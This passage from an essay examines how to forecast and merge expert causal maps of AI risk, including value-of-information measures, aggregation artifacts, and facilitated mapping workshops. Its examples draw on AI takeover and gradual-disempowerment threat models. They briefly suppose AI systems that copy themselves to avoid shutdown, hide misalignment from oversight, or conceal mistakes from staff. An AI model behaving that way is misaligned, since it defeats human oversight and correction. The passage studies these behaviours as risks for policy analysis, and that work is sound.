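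In *Beyond DAGs*, Osoba and Kosko (2019) describe a map's results as predictions of patterns. A map may settle on fixed values, repeat a cycle of states, or never settle into a regular pattern. In the last case, the result may have no clear meaning for policy. They turned Graham Allison's account of the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens an established one, into a map of relations between the United States and China. The map produced war-like conflict for nearly 80% of the input scenarios. This figure is the share of scenarios that led to conflict, with each treated as equally likely, and not an estimate of the probability of war.

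They also replaced the map's weights with -1, 0 or 1 and got similar results. This check is useful for AI risk maps, where the signs are usually easier to defend than the weights. A harder limitation is that fuzzy cognitive maps cannot easily be run backwards, from an outcome to the conditions that produce it. Someone who wants to know which conditions would prevent a loss of control has to try many combinations of inputs and check the outcome of each.

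### How much an answer would change a forecast

In its adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked how much the answer to a question would change someone's forecast. The measure, called value of information, involves an ultimate question U, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a possible crux C, such as whether AI models will be able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down by 2030:

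VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a forecaster's expected score would improve by moving from the probability q to the probability p, if p is right:

KL(p, q) = p log(p ÷ q) + (1 - p) log((1 - p) ÷ (1 - q))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show these abilities, in which case her estimate would rise to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if AI does not show them. With logarithms to base 10, the question's value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. That is about 2% of the maximum, 0.217, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

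Expressing the result as a share of the maximum makes it easier to compare people with different forecasts, because someone who is already almost certain has little left to learn. The maximum is 0.24 for a forecast of 25% but only 0.0034 for a forecast of 0.1%.

Disagreement about whether an event will happen does not make it a crux. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet this question had no value of information for the median participant in either group, and neither did the question of whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

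By contrast, structured interviews can produce more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then judged how much knowing the answers to the questions would change their estimates of extinction risk. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But even the best question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored only 6.34% of the maximum possible for informativeness.

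### How much an answer would reduce disagreement

The answer to a question may inform two people without bringing their forecasts closer together. Value of discrimination measures the expected reduction in the gap between their forecasts, which is the present gap minus the expected gap once the answer is known. The gap between forecasts a and b is KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). A negative value means that they should expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

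In another example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% whether or not AGI arrives. Bob puts it at 1% overall, 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it does not. The gap is now about 1.28. It would disappear if AGI arrived and grow to about 1.5 if it did not. The method combines Alice's and Bob's probabilities for AGI by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 50%. The expected gap is therefore about 0.76, and the value of discrimination is about 0.52.

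Neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50% figure. Alice's probabilities imply that the gap will almost certainly close, while Bob's imply that it will widen slightly on average, to about 1.52. A high discrimination value is therefore a compromise between two people's expectations, and one person may reasonably doubt that the question will bring them closer.

In the collaboration, the question of whether alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates had the most negative value. Many of the rankings are uncertain because the sample was small. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the eleven members of each group, the concerned group's top few questions by value of information stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

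### Causes, clues and the cost of asking

Like the forecasts about economic growth, both measures depend on what an event would reveal as well as what it would cause. Alignment researchers' estimates do not cause a catastrophe, so they would not belong on a map of its causes, although a change in them could be highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that new regulation might reduce the danger and still raise a forecaster's estimate of it, because passing the regulation could be a sign that AI had become alarming.

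In *Conditional Trees*, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had caused serious administrative harm, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. One reader was surprised, since such harm could serve as a warning and push governments to take the danger seriously. A map could show both that hidden dangers make warnings and extinction more likely, and that warnings lead to action that makes extinction less likely. The conditional probability combines these effects into one number. Avital Morris, one of the report's authors, replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question, and that they may not have expected this kind of warning to provoke a strong response.

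Forecasts about warnings were also unstable in the adversarial collaboration. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger than the first. In a ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened and about 23% if they did not. In a version that took about an hour, the figures were 17% and about 23%. The same kind of event therefore raised the estimated risk in the shorter version and lowered it in the longer one, perhaps because of extra thought or differences in wording.

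The sign test has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how likely a change of mind is. Suppose the holder of the normal-technology map puts the chance of losing control at 2%. They see a 10% chance that a good study will find that faster deployment weakens oversight, which would raise their estimate to 6%. The study has only about 3% of the maximum value of information, because they do not expect that result and it would still leave the risk fairly low. But it could reverse their view on whether to slow deployment, and an official choosing a policy may care more about that reversal than about a four-point rise in the estimated risk.

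Rosenberg and colleagues separately list "red flags", events that would greatly increase someone's estimate of the risk if they happened, however unlikely they are. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% after the two disasters, but thought the disasters so improbable that the question had little value of information. Red flags are closer to what the sign test finds, but they still concern the size of the risk rather than the effect of a policy.

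Conditional probabilities also take a lot of work to collect. One crux requires the probability of U, the probability of C, and the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C does not happen follows from these. But cruxes may interact, and covering every combination of four yes-or-no cruxes would take 16 conditional probabilities.

McCaslin and colleagues say the labour involved is a primary limitation of their method, and they recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A cause map could help choose those questions. For the three example maps, the obvious candidate is whether faster deployment strengthens or weakens oversight. The forecasting question would need to specify which organisations to study, how to measure oversight and by what date.

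## Merging maps by calculation, and the distortions it creates

An official can test the links in each of three maps, but will probably want a single map when there are fifty. Merging is useful because experts often know different parts of a problem, and some of their mistakes may cancel out. Interviewing people separately before merging their maps also means that nobody has to speak up in front of a superior, which Schuerkamp and colleagues consider an advantage over workshops.

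A group can merge its maps by discussion, or a mapper can calculate a merged map from the separate ones. Calculation is quick and applies the same rule to everyone, but the resulting map can have features that come from the rule rather than from anyone's beliefs. These features are called aggregation artifacts, and some can reverse the answer to a policy question.

### Which links to keep

Once the maps share a vocabulary, the mapper needs a rule for deciding which links to keep. Schuerkamp and colleagues take three rules from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual opinions into a collective one:

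- Union keeps every link that appears in at least one map.
- Majority keeps every link that appears in more than half of the maps.
- Intersection keeps only the links that appear in all of them.

Union keeps all seven links in the takeover, disempowerment and normal-technology maps, and intersection keeps none. Majority keeps only two, R → S (from competition to fast deployment) and S → O (from fast deployment to oversight). No link then leads to L, the lasting loss of human control, so the majority map no longer contains any of the three threat models.

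S → O is negative in the takeover map and positive in the normal-technology map, but the majority rule still counts it as a shared link because Schuerkamp and colleagues choose the links before looking at their weights. If the mapper counts positive and negative links separately, neither version of S → O has a majority, and only R → S remains.

Schuerkamp and colleagues compare the rules on nine criteria. The last six concern whether the merged map keeps a property that every individual map has.

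| Criterion | What it requires | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | A link in every map is also in the merged map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grounded | Every link in the merged map is in someone's map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous | Who drew which map makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflexive | Every concept still has a link to itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irreflexive | Still no concept has a link to itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
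| Transitive | Wherever A → B and B → C appear, so does A → C | No | No | Yes |
| Connected | Arrows still lead from any concept to any other | Yes | No | No |
| Cyclic | The merged map still has a loop | Yes | No | No |
| Acyclic | The merged map still has no loops | No | No | Yes |

All three rules meet the first five criteria, so only the last four help a mapper choose between them. Not all of the criteria are desirable in every project. Schuerkamp and colleagues would rather not preserve transitivity, because an arrow that only repeats an indirect effect is usually a mistake. They think anonymity suits participants with similar backgrounds but may be unwise when some know much more than others. Their main complaint is that the field had no agreed criteria. They found eight published alternatives to the usual merging method, but only two were published with a comparison to its results.

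The criteria apply to individual links, but a conclusion usually depends on a chain of links. A rule can therefore be grounded and still create a chain that is in nobody's map. It can also be unanimous and still lose a conclusion that everyone shares. For example, the takeover and disempowerment maps both imply that faster deployment is dangerous, but they have no links in common, so merging just these two by majority or intersection leaves no links.

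### How strong to make them

The mapper also has to combine the weights. The usual method, according to Schuerkamp and colleagues, is to keep every link and average its weight over the maps that contain it. Osoba and Kosko instead average over all the maps, entering a zero wherever a link is missing. They reason that an expert who leaves out a concept implies it has no causal relevance, but that inference is often wrong.

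| Link | Takeover | Disempowerment | Normal technology | Mean over holders | Mean with absences as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R → S | none | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| S → O | -0.6 | none | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| S → D | none | 0.9 | none | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| O → M | -0.8 | none | none | -0.8 | -0.27 |
| O → L | none | none | -0.7 | -0.7 | -0.23 |
| M → L | 0.9 | none | none | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| D → L | none | 0.7 | none | 0.7 | 0.23 |

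With either method, S → O is zero, so deployment speed (S) affects loss of control (L) only through institutions' dependence on AI (D). The merged effect of S on L is 0.9 × 0.7 = +0.63 if each link is averaged only over the maps that include it, and 0.3 × 0.23 = +0.07 if missing links count as zero. The effects in the three separate maps are +0.432, +0.63 and -0.42, which average +0.214. An official could therefore get +0.63, +0.07 or +0.214 from the same maps, depending on the method.

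When a link's weight is averaged only over the people who drew it, a link that one person drew counts as much as a link that everyone drew. The merged effect of +0.63 is the disempowerment map's value, unaffected by the other two maps. Schuerkamp and colleagues give the example of an expert who believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that it does them no good. That mistake would enter the merged map at full strength even if nobody else had drawn the link.

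Counting absences as zero has the opposite fault. If only one of three people holds a link, its weight falls to a third. The effect of a chain of two such links falls to a ninth, and that of a chain of three to a twenty-seventh. Averaging people's conclusions instead would reduce the effect of each chain only to a third. The method therefore penalises long arguments that few people hold, including most accounts of AI catastrophe.

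A mapper can also give some experts more weight than others. Osoba and Kosko suggest basing the weights on test scores or the accuracy of past predictions, and they allow a different weight for each link. In their example, they merge two maps about strokes and blood clotting and treat one expert as twice as credible as the other. This makes sense where experts have a track record, but nobody has one on AI takeover, and the camps disagree about whose judgment to trust. The merged weight on S → O is -0.2 if the mapper trusts the takeover map twice as much as the normal-technology map, and +0.2 if the mapper does the reverse. The mapper's opinion of the authors would then decide the sign of this link, which is the main question in dispute.

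Osoba and Kosko defend averaging mainly on statistical grounds. If the experts are roughly a random sample, the average of their maps gets closer to the average for all experts as the sample grows. They add that the result may still be representative if the experts' views are somewhat correlated. But a larger sample does not correct a mistake that most experts share, and the average can be a belief that no expert holds, as with S → O.

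### Contradictions that cancel out

The zero on S → O is the most damaging artifact in the example because it hides the only direct contradiction between the three maps, which is also a crux for two of the people who hold them. Both think deployment speed has a considerable effect on oversight, but on the merged map their disagreement looks the same as a consensus that speed has no effect.

Osoba and Kosko describe a way to stop opposite links from cancelling, which Kosko proposed in his original work on fuzzy cognitive maps. The mapper pairs each concept with its opposite. For example, "effective oversight" is paired with "nominal oversight", and a minus link to effective oversight becomes a plus link to nominal oversight. The merged map then shows the contradiction as a link of 0.6 from fast deployment to each. The drawback is that the map has twice as many concepts.

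Keeping both versions of the link creates a different problem, because each way into oversight can now combine with each way out of it. There are four chains from S to L through O:

| Version of S → O | Rest of the chain | Effect on L | Whose map contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus | O → M → L | +0.432 | Takeover |
| Plus | O → L | -0.42 | Normal technology |
| Minus | O → L | +0.42 | Nobody's |
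| Plus | O → M → L | -0.432 | Nobody's |

Adding R → S at the front produces a still longer chain, R → S → O → M → L, in which competition speeds up deployment, speed weakens oversight, misalignment goes undetected and humans lose control. Nobody's map contains that chain either, but it is not necessarily a mistake. Pooling knowledge is meant to connect what different people know, and Kokotajlo and colleagues would probably accept this chain, since a race drives their story. The last chain in the table is more doubtful. It combines Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that organisations learn from deploying AI with the view of hidden misalignment in *AI 2027*. A mapper should ask both groups about it before letting it affect a result.

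Merging can also count the same influence twice. In the takeover map, oversight has an effect of -0.72 on loss of control, through undetected misalignment. In the normal-technology map, it has an effect of -0.7, through a direct link. If each link's weight is averaged over only the maps that contain it, the merged map keeps both routes and the total effect is -1.42. That might be right if the two essays describe separate protections, but if they describe the same protection in different detail, the merged map makes oversight look about twice as powerful as it is in either original map.

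This can change what the official should do. Suppose new evidence shows that faster deployment strengthens oversight, with a weight of +0.6. If oversight protects in two separate ways, with a combined weight of -1.42, the total effect of speed on loss of control is 0.63 - 0.6 × 1.42 = -0.22, and slowing down would be a mistake. If the two routes are really one, with a weight of -0.7, the total is 0.63 - 0.6 × 0.7 = +0.21, and slowing down would help.

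Averaging can reverse a conclusion on which everyone agrees. Suppose two people think that faster deployment matters because of its effect on government control of AI projects. One thinks that speed greatly increases government control (0.9), which slightly raises the risk of losing human control (0.2). The other thinks that speed slightly reduces government control (-0.2), which greatly reduces that risk (-0.9). Multiplying the two weights gives a path effect of +0.18 for each person, so both consider speed dangerous. The average weights are +0.35 and -0.35, so the merged map has a path effect of about -0.12 and implies that faster deployment is safer.

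### Loops and probabilities

Merging can create feedback that nobody believes in. Schuerkamp and colleagues show that majority voting can turn three loop-free maps into a loop. Here is how it could happen with AI risk:

- One person thinks that dependence on AI leads to lax oversight, which lets AI companies gain political influence.
- Another thinks that lax oversight lets the companies gain influence, which they use to make institutions more dependent on AI.
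- A third thinks that the companies' influence makes institutions more dependent, which leads to lax oversight.

Each of the three links appears in two of the three maps, so the majority map keeps them all, and they form a reinforcing loop. If every link has a weight of 0.8, the loop roughly doubles the effect of any change. The calculation gives the same result whether the loop is real and each person noticed two of its three links, or the three people disagree about where the trouble starts.

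Under the union rule, merging just two people's maps can create a loop that neither person drew. In another of Schuerkamp and colleagues' examples, one map has an arrow from food intake to exercise and another has the reverse arrow, so the merged map has a loop between them. Such loops make it hard to merge Bayesian networks, which cannot contain them. Fuzzy cognitive maps can always be merged into another fuzzy cognitive map, which Osoba and Kosko consider an advantage. The merged map will always run, but it may contain loops that no one would agree with.

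Averaging probabilities can distort the merged map even when the experts agree about every arrow. Suppose two experts think that a catastrophe requires two independent steps. One gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 0.09. A mapper who averages their probabilities gets 0.5 for each step and 0.25 for the catastrophe, nearly three times either expert's estimate.

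The mapper could instead average the experts' probabilities for each combination of outcomes. This keeps the chance of catastrophe at 0.09, but the steps are no longer independent. In the merged forecast, the second step has an 18% chance if the first happens and an 82% chance if it does not, even though neither expert thinks the first step makes the second less likely. The mapper can preserve the experts' shared conclusion or their shared belief that the steps are independent, but not both.

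In the AI debate, merging may more often understate the panel's average forecast than overstate it, because someone worried about one step is probably worried about the others too. Suppose a catastrophe requires five independent steps, and one person gives each a probability of 0.9 while another gives each 0.1. Their forecasts are 59% and 0.001%, which average about 30%. Averaging their probabilities for each step first gives 0.5 per step, and a forecast of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An official who saw only the merged steps would think the panel was far less worried than it is on average.

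### Limits on any merging rule

Better rules can avoid some of these artifacts, but mathematics limits what any rule can do. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) studies which properties of individual graphs survive merging. Its main result extends Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow showed that if a rule always combines people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options only by how people rank those two, then it must always copy the same person's ranking. Endriss and Grandi prove similar results for many other kinds of graph. Under some conditions, the only possible rules are those that keep the links on which a fixed subgroup agrees. Under slightly stronger conditions, the rule must copy one person's graph.

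These theorems do not rule out merging cause maps in general, because a cause map does not need the properties of a ranking. A good cause map is usually not transitive, for example. But union, majority voting and averaging all meet Arrow's condition that each pair be judged separately. They process one link at a time, so they ignore the fact that S → O is the first step in two opposing arguments.

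Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List listed some arguably reasonable requirements for merging causal models and proved that no method meets them all. They then tried relaxing their assumptions, but in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) find none of the relaxed versions very satisfactory. The problem arises even with simple diagrams that have no equations or weights.

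Alrajeh and colleagues respond by merging only compatible models. Unlike signs and weights, the equations in their models can show whether one cause is enough on its own. In one standard example, two children throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, so stopping one child does not save the bottle.

Roughly speaking, two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model can serve as the authority on what determines it. The merged model then uses that model's equation. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense, every conclusion that holds in either model also holds in the merged one. Averaging maps, as described above, does not guarantee this. Real models often fail the compatibility test, so Alrajeh and colleagues also define two looser kinds of compatibility, and a way to split models so that the mapper can set aside the parts that conflict and merge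 the rest. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extends the approach to experts who give different causes for the same variable because they specialise in different things. The takeover and disempowerment maps may well differ for this reason, since they give different causes of losing control without ruling out each other's.

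In the example, a mapper following this approach would set S → O aside, merge the other links where possible and keep two versions of the result, one with a minus sign on S → O and one with a plus. Alrajeh and colleagues would then have the policymaker give each version a probability, based on how reliable the experts seem, and work out the probability that a policy succeeds. Suppose the policymaker thinks there is a 60% chance that speed weakens oversight. Slowing deployment helps in the minus version, but in the plus version it helps only if the two routes from oversight to loss of control are the same. Slowing down therefore has a 60% chance of helping if the routes are separate and a 100% chance if they are the same. The policymaker can see from this that the next thing to ask the experts is whether the routes are separate, which would not be clear from a merged weight of zero.

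The method works only for models without loops, so it could not handle the reinforcing process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also needs equations, but people can barely agree on whether most links in the AI debate are positive or negative.

### Evidence from two fisheries

The best evidence for merging comes from research on fishing, where merged maps from people who use or manage a fishery have come close to scientific opinion. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2020), 218 people in north-western Germany (135 anglers, 52 angling club managers and 31 fisheries managers) drew maps of what affects the number of pike. Seventeen fisheries scientists also drew maps, and their average served as the reference. All participants received the same list of concepts, such as spawning grounds and angling pressure, and could add their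 own.

The researchers merged the 218 maps in two ways. The one-step method averaged all of them, using means over holders. The two-step method averaged the maps within each of the three groups, then took the median of the three group values for each link. The researchers compared the strong links in the two-step map with those in the scientists' map. About 70% of the strong links that appeared in either map appeared in both, compared with 53% to 63% for the maps of single groups and about 30% for a merged map made from random ones. Over 10,000 simulated changes to the fishery, the two-step map's results were also closer on average to those of the scientists' map than any single group's results were.

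The lead author's dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), reprints the article with further results. The one-step map scored 0.36 and the two-step map 0.65 on a scale that combines structure and simulated behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match with the scientists. Adding more people eventually made the one-step map worse but kept improving the two-step map.

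Aminpour and colleagues suggest that people in the same role influence one another and share biases, which a large one-step average amplifies. Another possible explanation is that averaging each link only over the people who drew it keeps even rare links at full strength, so a larger crowd also adds more stray links. Grouping also changes how much influence each person has. Anglers made up 62% of the participants but only one of the three groups, so a fisheries manager counted for roughly four times as much as an angler in the two-step method. About 85% of the fisheries managers had completed specialist training, compared with 7% of the anglers, so part of the improvement may come from giving more influence to people who knew more.

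Grouping raised the score more than using the median did. Averaging within groups and then taking the mean of the three results raised it from 0.36 to 0.56, and taking the median instead of the mean raised it further, to 0.65. The researchers tried five methods on the same data, so the best method's advantage may be partly luck.

A second study, *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2021), looked at striped bass in Massachusetts. In the earlier version in the dissertation, 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 managers drew maps online. They had to include five concepts and could choose the rest. Eight fisheries experts then rated four merged maps, one for each group and one combining all three, without knowing which was which.

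| Merged map | Rated accuracy of structure | Rated accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 65% | 75% |
| Managers | 55% | 50% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |

The percentages are ratings on a seven-point scale, converted to run from 0% to 100%, not the share of links that were right. The experts also judged that about 20% of the joint map's concepts were unnecessary or missing, compared with 32% to 55% for the single groups' maps. However, the joint map drew on 32 people and each of the others on 8 to 13, so these comparisons do not separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of having more people. The published article also reports random experiments in which more diverse knowledge improved a group's results, judged against an existing model for managing the fishery. It warns that diversity helps only with a proper merging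 process.

Both studies mainly measured agreement with specialists, and the pike researchers acknowledge that their reference map may not represent the best available science. Their participants were also unusually well informed, since German anglers have to take a 30-hour course to get a licence. The researchers do not know whether the results would hold for a subject like AI risk, where people disagree about what belongs in the system.

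Taking the median weight, the merging rule that worked best for pike, would be a poor choice for the example maps. The median of three weights is zero unless at least two of them have the same sign. If each example map stood for a group, only R → S would remain, with a weight of 0.4. This helps remove one group's mistakes, but it also removes any account of catastrophe that only one camp believes.

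The striped bass study gives four conditions for relying on a crowd: its members hold diverse opinions, judge independently, draw on their own local knowledge, and have a way to combine their answers. Anglers on different lakes can meet the first three. These are harder to meet for people who discuss AI takeover, because they have mostly read the same essays and none of them has seen a takeover happen. The conditions are easier to meet for links that people can observe today. For example, staff at a hundred organisations could each map how the speed of AI adoption has affected oversight where they work, and merging their maps would give evidence about S → O.

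### Repairs

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the distortions. A merged map may resemble the individual maps and still produce very different results when someone runs it. *Learning-based aggregation of quasi-nonlinear fuzzy cognitive maps* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the merged weights to bring the map's results closer to those of the individual maps from the same starting conditions, while keeping the weights reasonably close to the individual ones. The method clearly outperformed existing methods on artificial maps and in a case study.

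This would help with the gap between +0.63, +0.07 and +0.214 in the example, since a mapper could adjust the weights until the merged effect of speed was close to the average of the effects in the three maps. But it would not help when those effects conflict. The average effect in the takeover and normal-technology maps alone is (0.432 - 0.42) ÷ 2 = 0.006. A merged map that reproduced this average would imply that deployment speed hardly matters, which neither side believes.

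*Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026) describes a method that changes the experts' weights for each question. It draws on the legal principle that evidence is relevant if it bears on the matter in dispute and makes a fact more or less probable. The method first merges all the maps and runs the merged map on the question. It then uses a calculation modelled on Bayes' theorem to estimate how far each expert's answer differs from the group's, and gives more weight to the experts who differ most.

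Applied in simplified form to the effect of speed on loss of control, this rule would compare each map's answer with the average of +0.214 and give the takeover map 17% of the weight, the disempowerment map 33% and the normal-technology map 50%. This keeps a minority view from being averaged away, but a person can also differ from the group by being wrong. Adigun and colleagues demonstrated the method on seven artificial experts, made by randomly distorting one map of the causes of strokes, so an expert that stood out may only have been distorted more. When they initially gave one expert half of the total weight, its final share on four test questions was between 8% and 13%, less than the 14% it would have had with equal weights. Its large initial weight had pulled the group's answer close to its own, and the rule gives less weight to experts who differ little from the group.

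A simpler fix is to stop counting a claim's absence from a map as a denial of that claim. The Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence gives each claim two numbers. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports the claim, and plausibility is the share that does not contradict it. A mapper can count each person's map as an equal share of the evidence. One of the three example maps supports the claim that faster deployment weakens oversight, one contradicts it and one omits it, so its belief is 1/3 and its plausibility is 2/3. One map supports the claim that faster deployment makes institutions more dependent on AI and the other two omit it, so its belief is 1/3 and its plausibility is 1.

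The width of the range shows how much the mapper has yet to find out. To narrow it, the mapper has to ask the people who were silent. If the holders of the other two maps denied that faster deployment increases dependence, the range would shrink to a single value of 1/3. If they agreed, it would shrink to 1. These numbers measure only the share of the panel that supports a claim, which can be false even if everyone supports it.

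The mapper can also leave the maps unmerged. A computer can calculate the effect of slowing deployment in each of fifty maps, then report how many count in favour of it, how many count against it, and which links differ between the two groups. A union map without weights is still useful as an index if the mapper labels each link with the names of the people who drew it, and with both signs where they conflict. The mapper can then use it to find people who contradict each other, but those people would need to hear each other's reasons to find out whether they still disagree.

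## Building a joint map in a workshop, and the facilitator's influence

In a workshop, people with conflicting maps can hear each other's reasons, ask what someone meant by a concept, object to a link and change their minds. None of this can happen when a mapper merges finished maps by calculation. But the joint map also depends on who attended, who spoke up and how the facilitator used what they said.

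### From invitation to final map

The facilitator first agrees on a question and a list of participants with the client who wants the map. In SODA, the facilitator may then interview the participants, map each person's views and combine the maps before the group meets. People will recognise some of their own ideas on the joint map, but the facilitator has already decided which ideas match. The group can also start with a blank wall or screen. Participants then see every merger of ideas as it happens, but they read other people's ideas before giving their own, so the ideas are no longer independent.

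In group model building, participants usually begin by writing down variables on their own. The facilitator collects these from each person in turn, asks how the variables affect one another and draws the links where everyone can see them. Some facilitators add a link only if the whole group accepts it. This resembles merging by intersection, except that people can persuade one another first. Under this rule, one stubborn participant can keep a link off the map, but a link can also be added because someone who disagrees is too tired to object.

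If the client wants a working simulation, the team may do some of the modelling out of the participants' sight. In *Group Model Building*, Andersen, Vennix and colleagues recall that the team typically worked through the night in pilot projects at the University at Albany. The Albany group later divided the work among five roles, after a first project that had mixed leading the discussion with building the model.

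### Mapping the risks of an energy project

A project in Scotland's Shetland Islands shows what a session in the SODA tradition involves. *Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world* (Ackermann, Howick and colleagues, 2012) describes the project in detail, and a later journal article, *Systemic risk elicitation* (2014), covers the process. The islands' main power station needed replacing. The electricity distribution company was testing ways to use more renewable energy without endangering the supply and wanted to know what could go wrong.

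The team ran three workshops of four to five hours, each with 8 to 16 people. The first was for the project's researchers and managers, the second for islanders, including councillors and wind farm owners, and the third for the company's technical staff.

Participants worked in pairs, each with a laptop running Group Explorer, a group support system that lets many people contribute at once. They typed in risks, which appeared on a public screen so that others could build on them. The facilitator sorted the risks into themes as they arrived, which made gaps easier to spot. Participants then linked the risks with arrows meaning "may lead to". Explaining the links prompted them to think of more risks.

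The facilitator next picked out the "key" risks, which were strongly affected by other risks and also affected others. The pairs rated how much damage each of these could do, from 0 to 100. They also considered which risks were most likely in the next six months and which by 2013, when the company had to confirm its choice of energy sources. The ratings were shown on the screen for discussion.

Ackermann and colleagues say that this kind of software reduces pressure to conform because contributions are anonymous. In Shetland, the anonymity was only partial, because people knew what their partners had typed and the facilitator had a separate screen that showed who was contributing what.

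| Workshop | Statements | Links | Links per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | 145 | 150 | 1.03 |
| Islanders | 207 | 290 | 1.40 |
| Technical staff | 156 | 197 | 1.26 |

The project team's map has the fewest links per statement. Ackermann and colleagues explain that this workshop was a pilot in which the group spent more time on themes, and that they changed the agenda afterwards. If they are right, a decision about the timetable affected how interconnected the risks appeared. The comparison is imperfect because the participants also differed, and the team added material from follow-up interviews after the second and third workshops. Even the islanders drew fewer than 1% of the 42,642 possible links between their 207 statements, so most missing links on such a map are probably ones that nobody considered.

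Participants liked the process. One said that the usual risk assessments came from the same like-minded people each time, and that the workshop had revealed connections those assessments would have missed. But there was no comparison group, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that three workshops are few. The team could not include the regulator or a key supplier. People who had not attended found the maps overwhelming and preferred lists, so the team reported its results using both. Participants also received workbooks for correcting and extending the maps afterwards, but sent back very little, so a facilitator may not be able to rely on people to fix mistakes later.

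*Accounting for Systemic Risk in Analysis of Crisis Scenarios* reports that mappers have since applied similar methods to larger risks, including pandemics and risks involving critical infrastructure. It also reviews the national risk assessments of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and finds that the assessments rarely mention systemic risk and never account for it.

### The facilitator's choices

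The choice of participants may matter most. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices took part in the study, which included mapping workshops. They identified potential hazards that were missing from the city's public register of algorithms, including people being unable to contest wrong decisions. The researchers were mainly studying the register, so they did not involve the tool's developers. That was reasonable, but developers might have added technical failures that nobody else knew about. Similarly, a workshop of safety researchers from AI companies would probably produce a map with a lot about misalignment and little about courts, taxes or elections.

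The opening question also limits what participants suggest. "How could AI systems seize power?" would discourage people from mentioning a gradual loss of control. The facilitator then has to reword and merge the answers. Suppose one participant types "staff stop checking the AI's work" and another types "the AI hides its mistakes from staff". A hurried facilitator might file both under "poor oversight", but the first describes people giving up control and the second describes a system deceiving them. Merging them would remove the distinction that separates *Gradual Disempowerment* from *AI 2027*.

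The map's layout can also subtly affect what participants add and discuss. A concept in the middle of the screen is likely to attract more links than one in a corner, and participants cannot discuss a part of the map that is out of view.

The facilitator also influences when an argument ends. *Decision Development in Facilitated Modelling Workshops* (Franco and Rouwette, 2011) cites earlier research on "routing statements", which are remarks that steer a discussion. For example, "Let's look at what follows from hidden misalignment" moves the group on, while "So we agree that speed weakens oversight" sums up what people have said as a conclusion. The research found that remarks that move a group on work best when they are well timed, concern the substance and are not too controlling. Remarks that sum up work best when they are positive about what the group has done. The research studied group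 discussion in general rather than mapping workshops, but if the findings carry over, a facilitator could steer a group most effectively by being tactful, and participants might not notice.

These choices can compound. Take the pooled map of the three example accounts, in which competition between developers leads to fast deployment, which affects both oversight and institutions' dependence on AI. Oversight in turn affects undetected misalignment. A facilitator who fears a takeover might make the outcome "AI systems seize control", and one who fears gradual disempowerment might make it "people gradually give up control". Assume that participants link oversight and undetected misalignment only to the seizure, and dependence only to the gradual loss. Suppose also that the facilitator uses a simple version of the Shetland rule and asks people to rate only concepts with links both in and out:

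| Outcome chosen by the facilitator | Concepts the group rates |
|---|---|
| AI systems seize control | Deployment speed, oversight, undetected misalignment |
| People gradually give up control | Deployment speed, oversight, dependence on AI |
| Both, each leading to "people cannot regain control" | All four of these, and the two routes to losing control |

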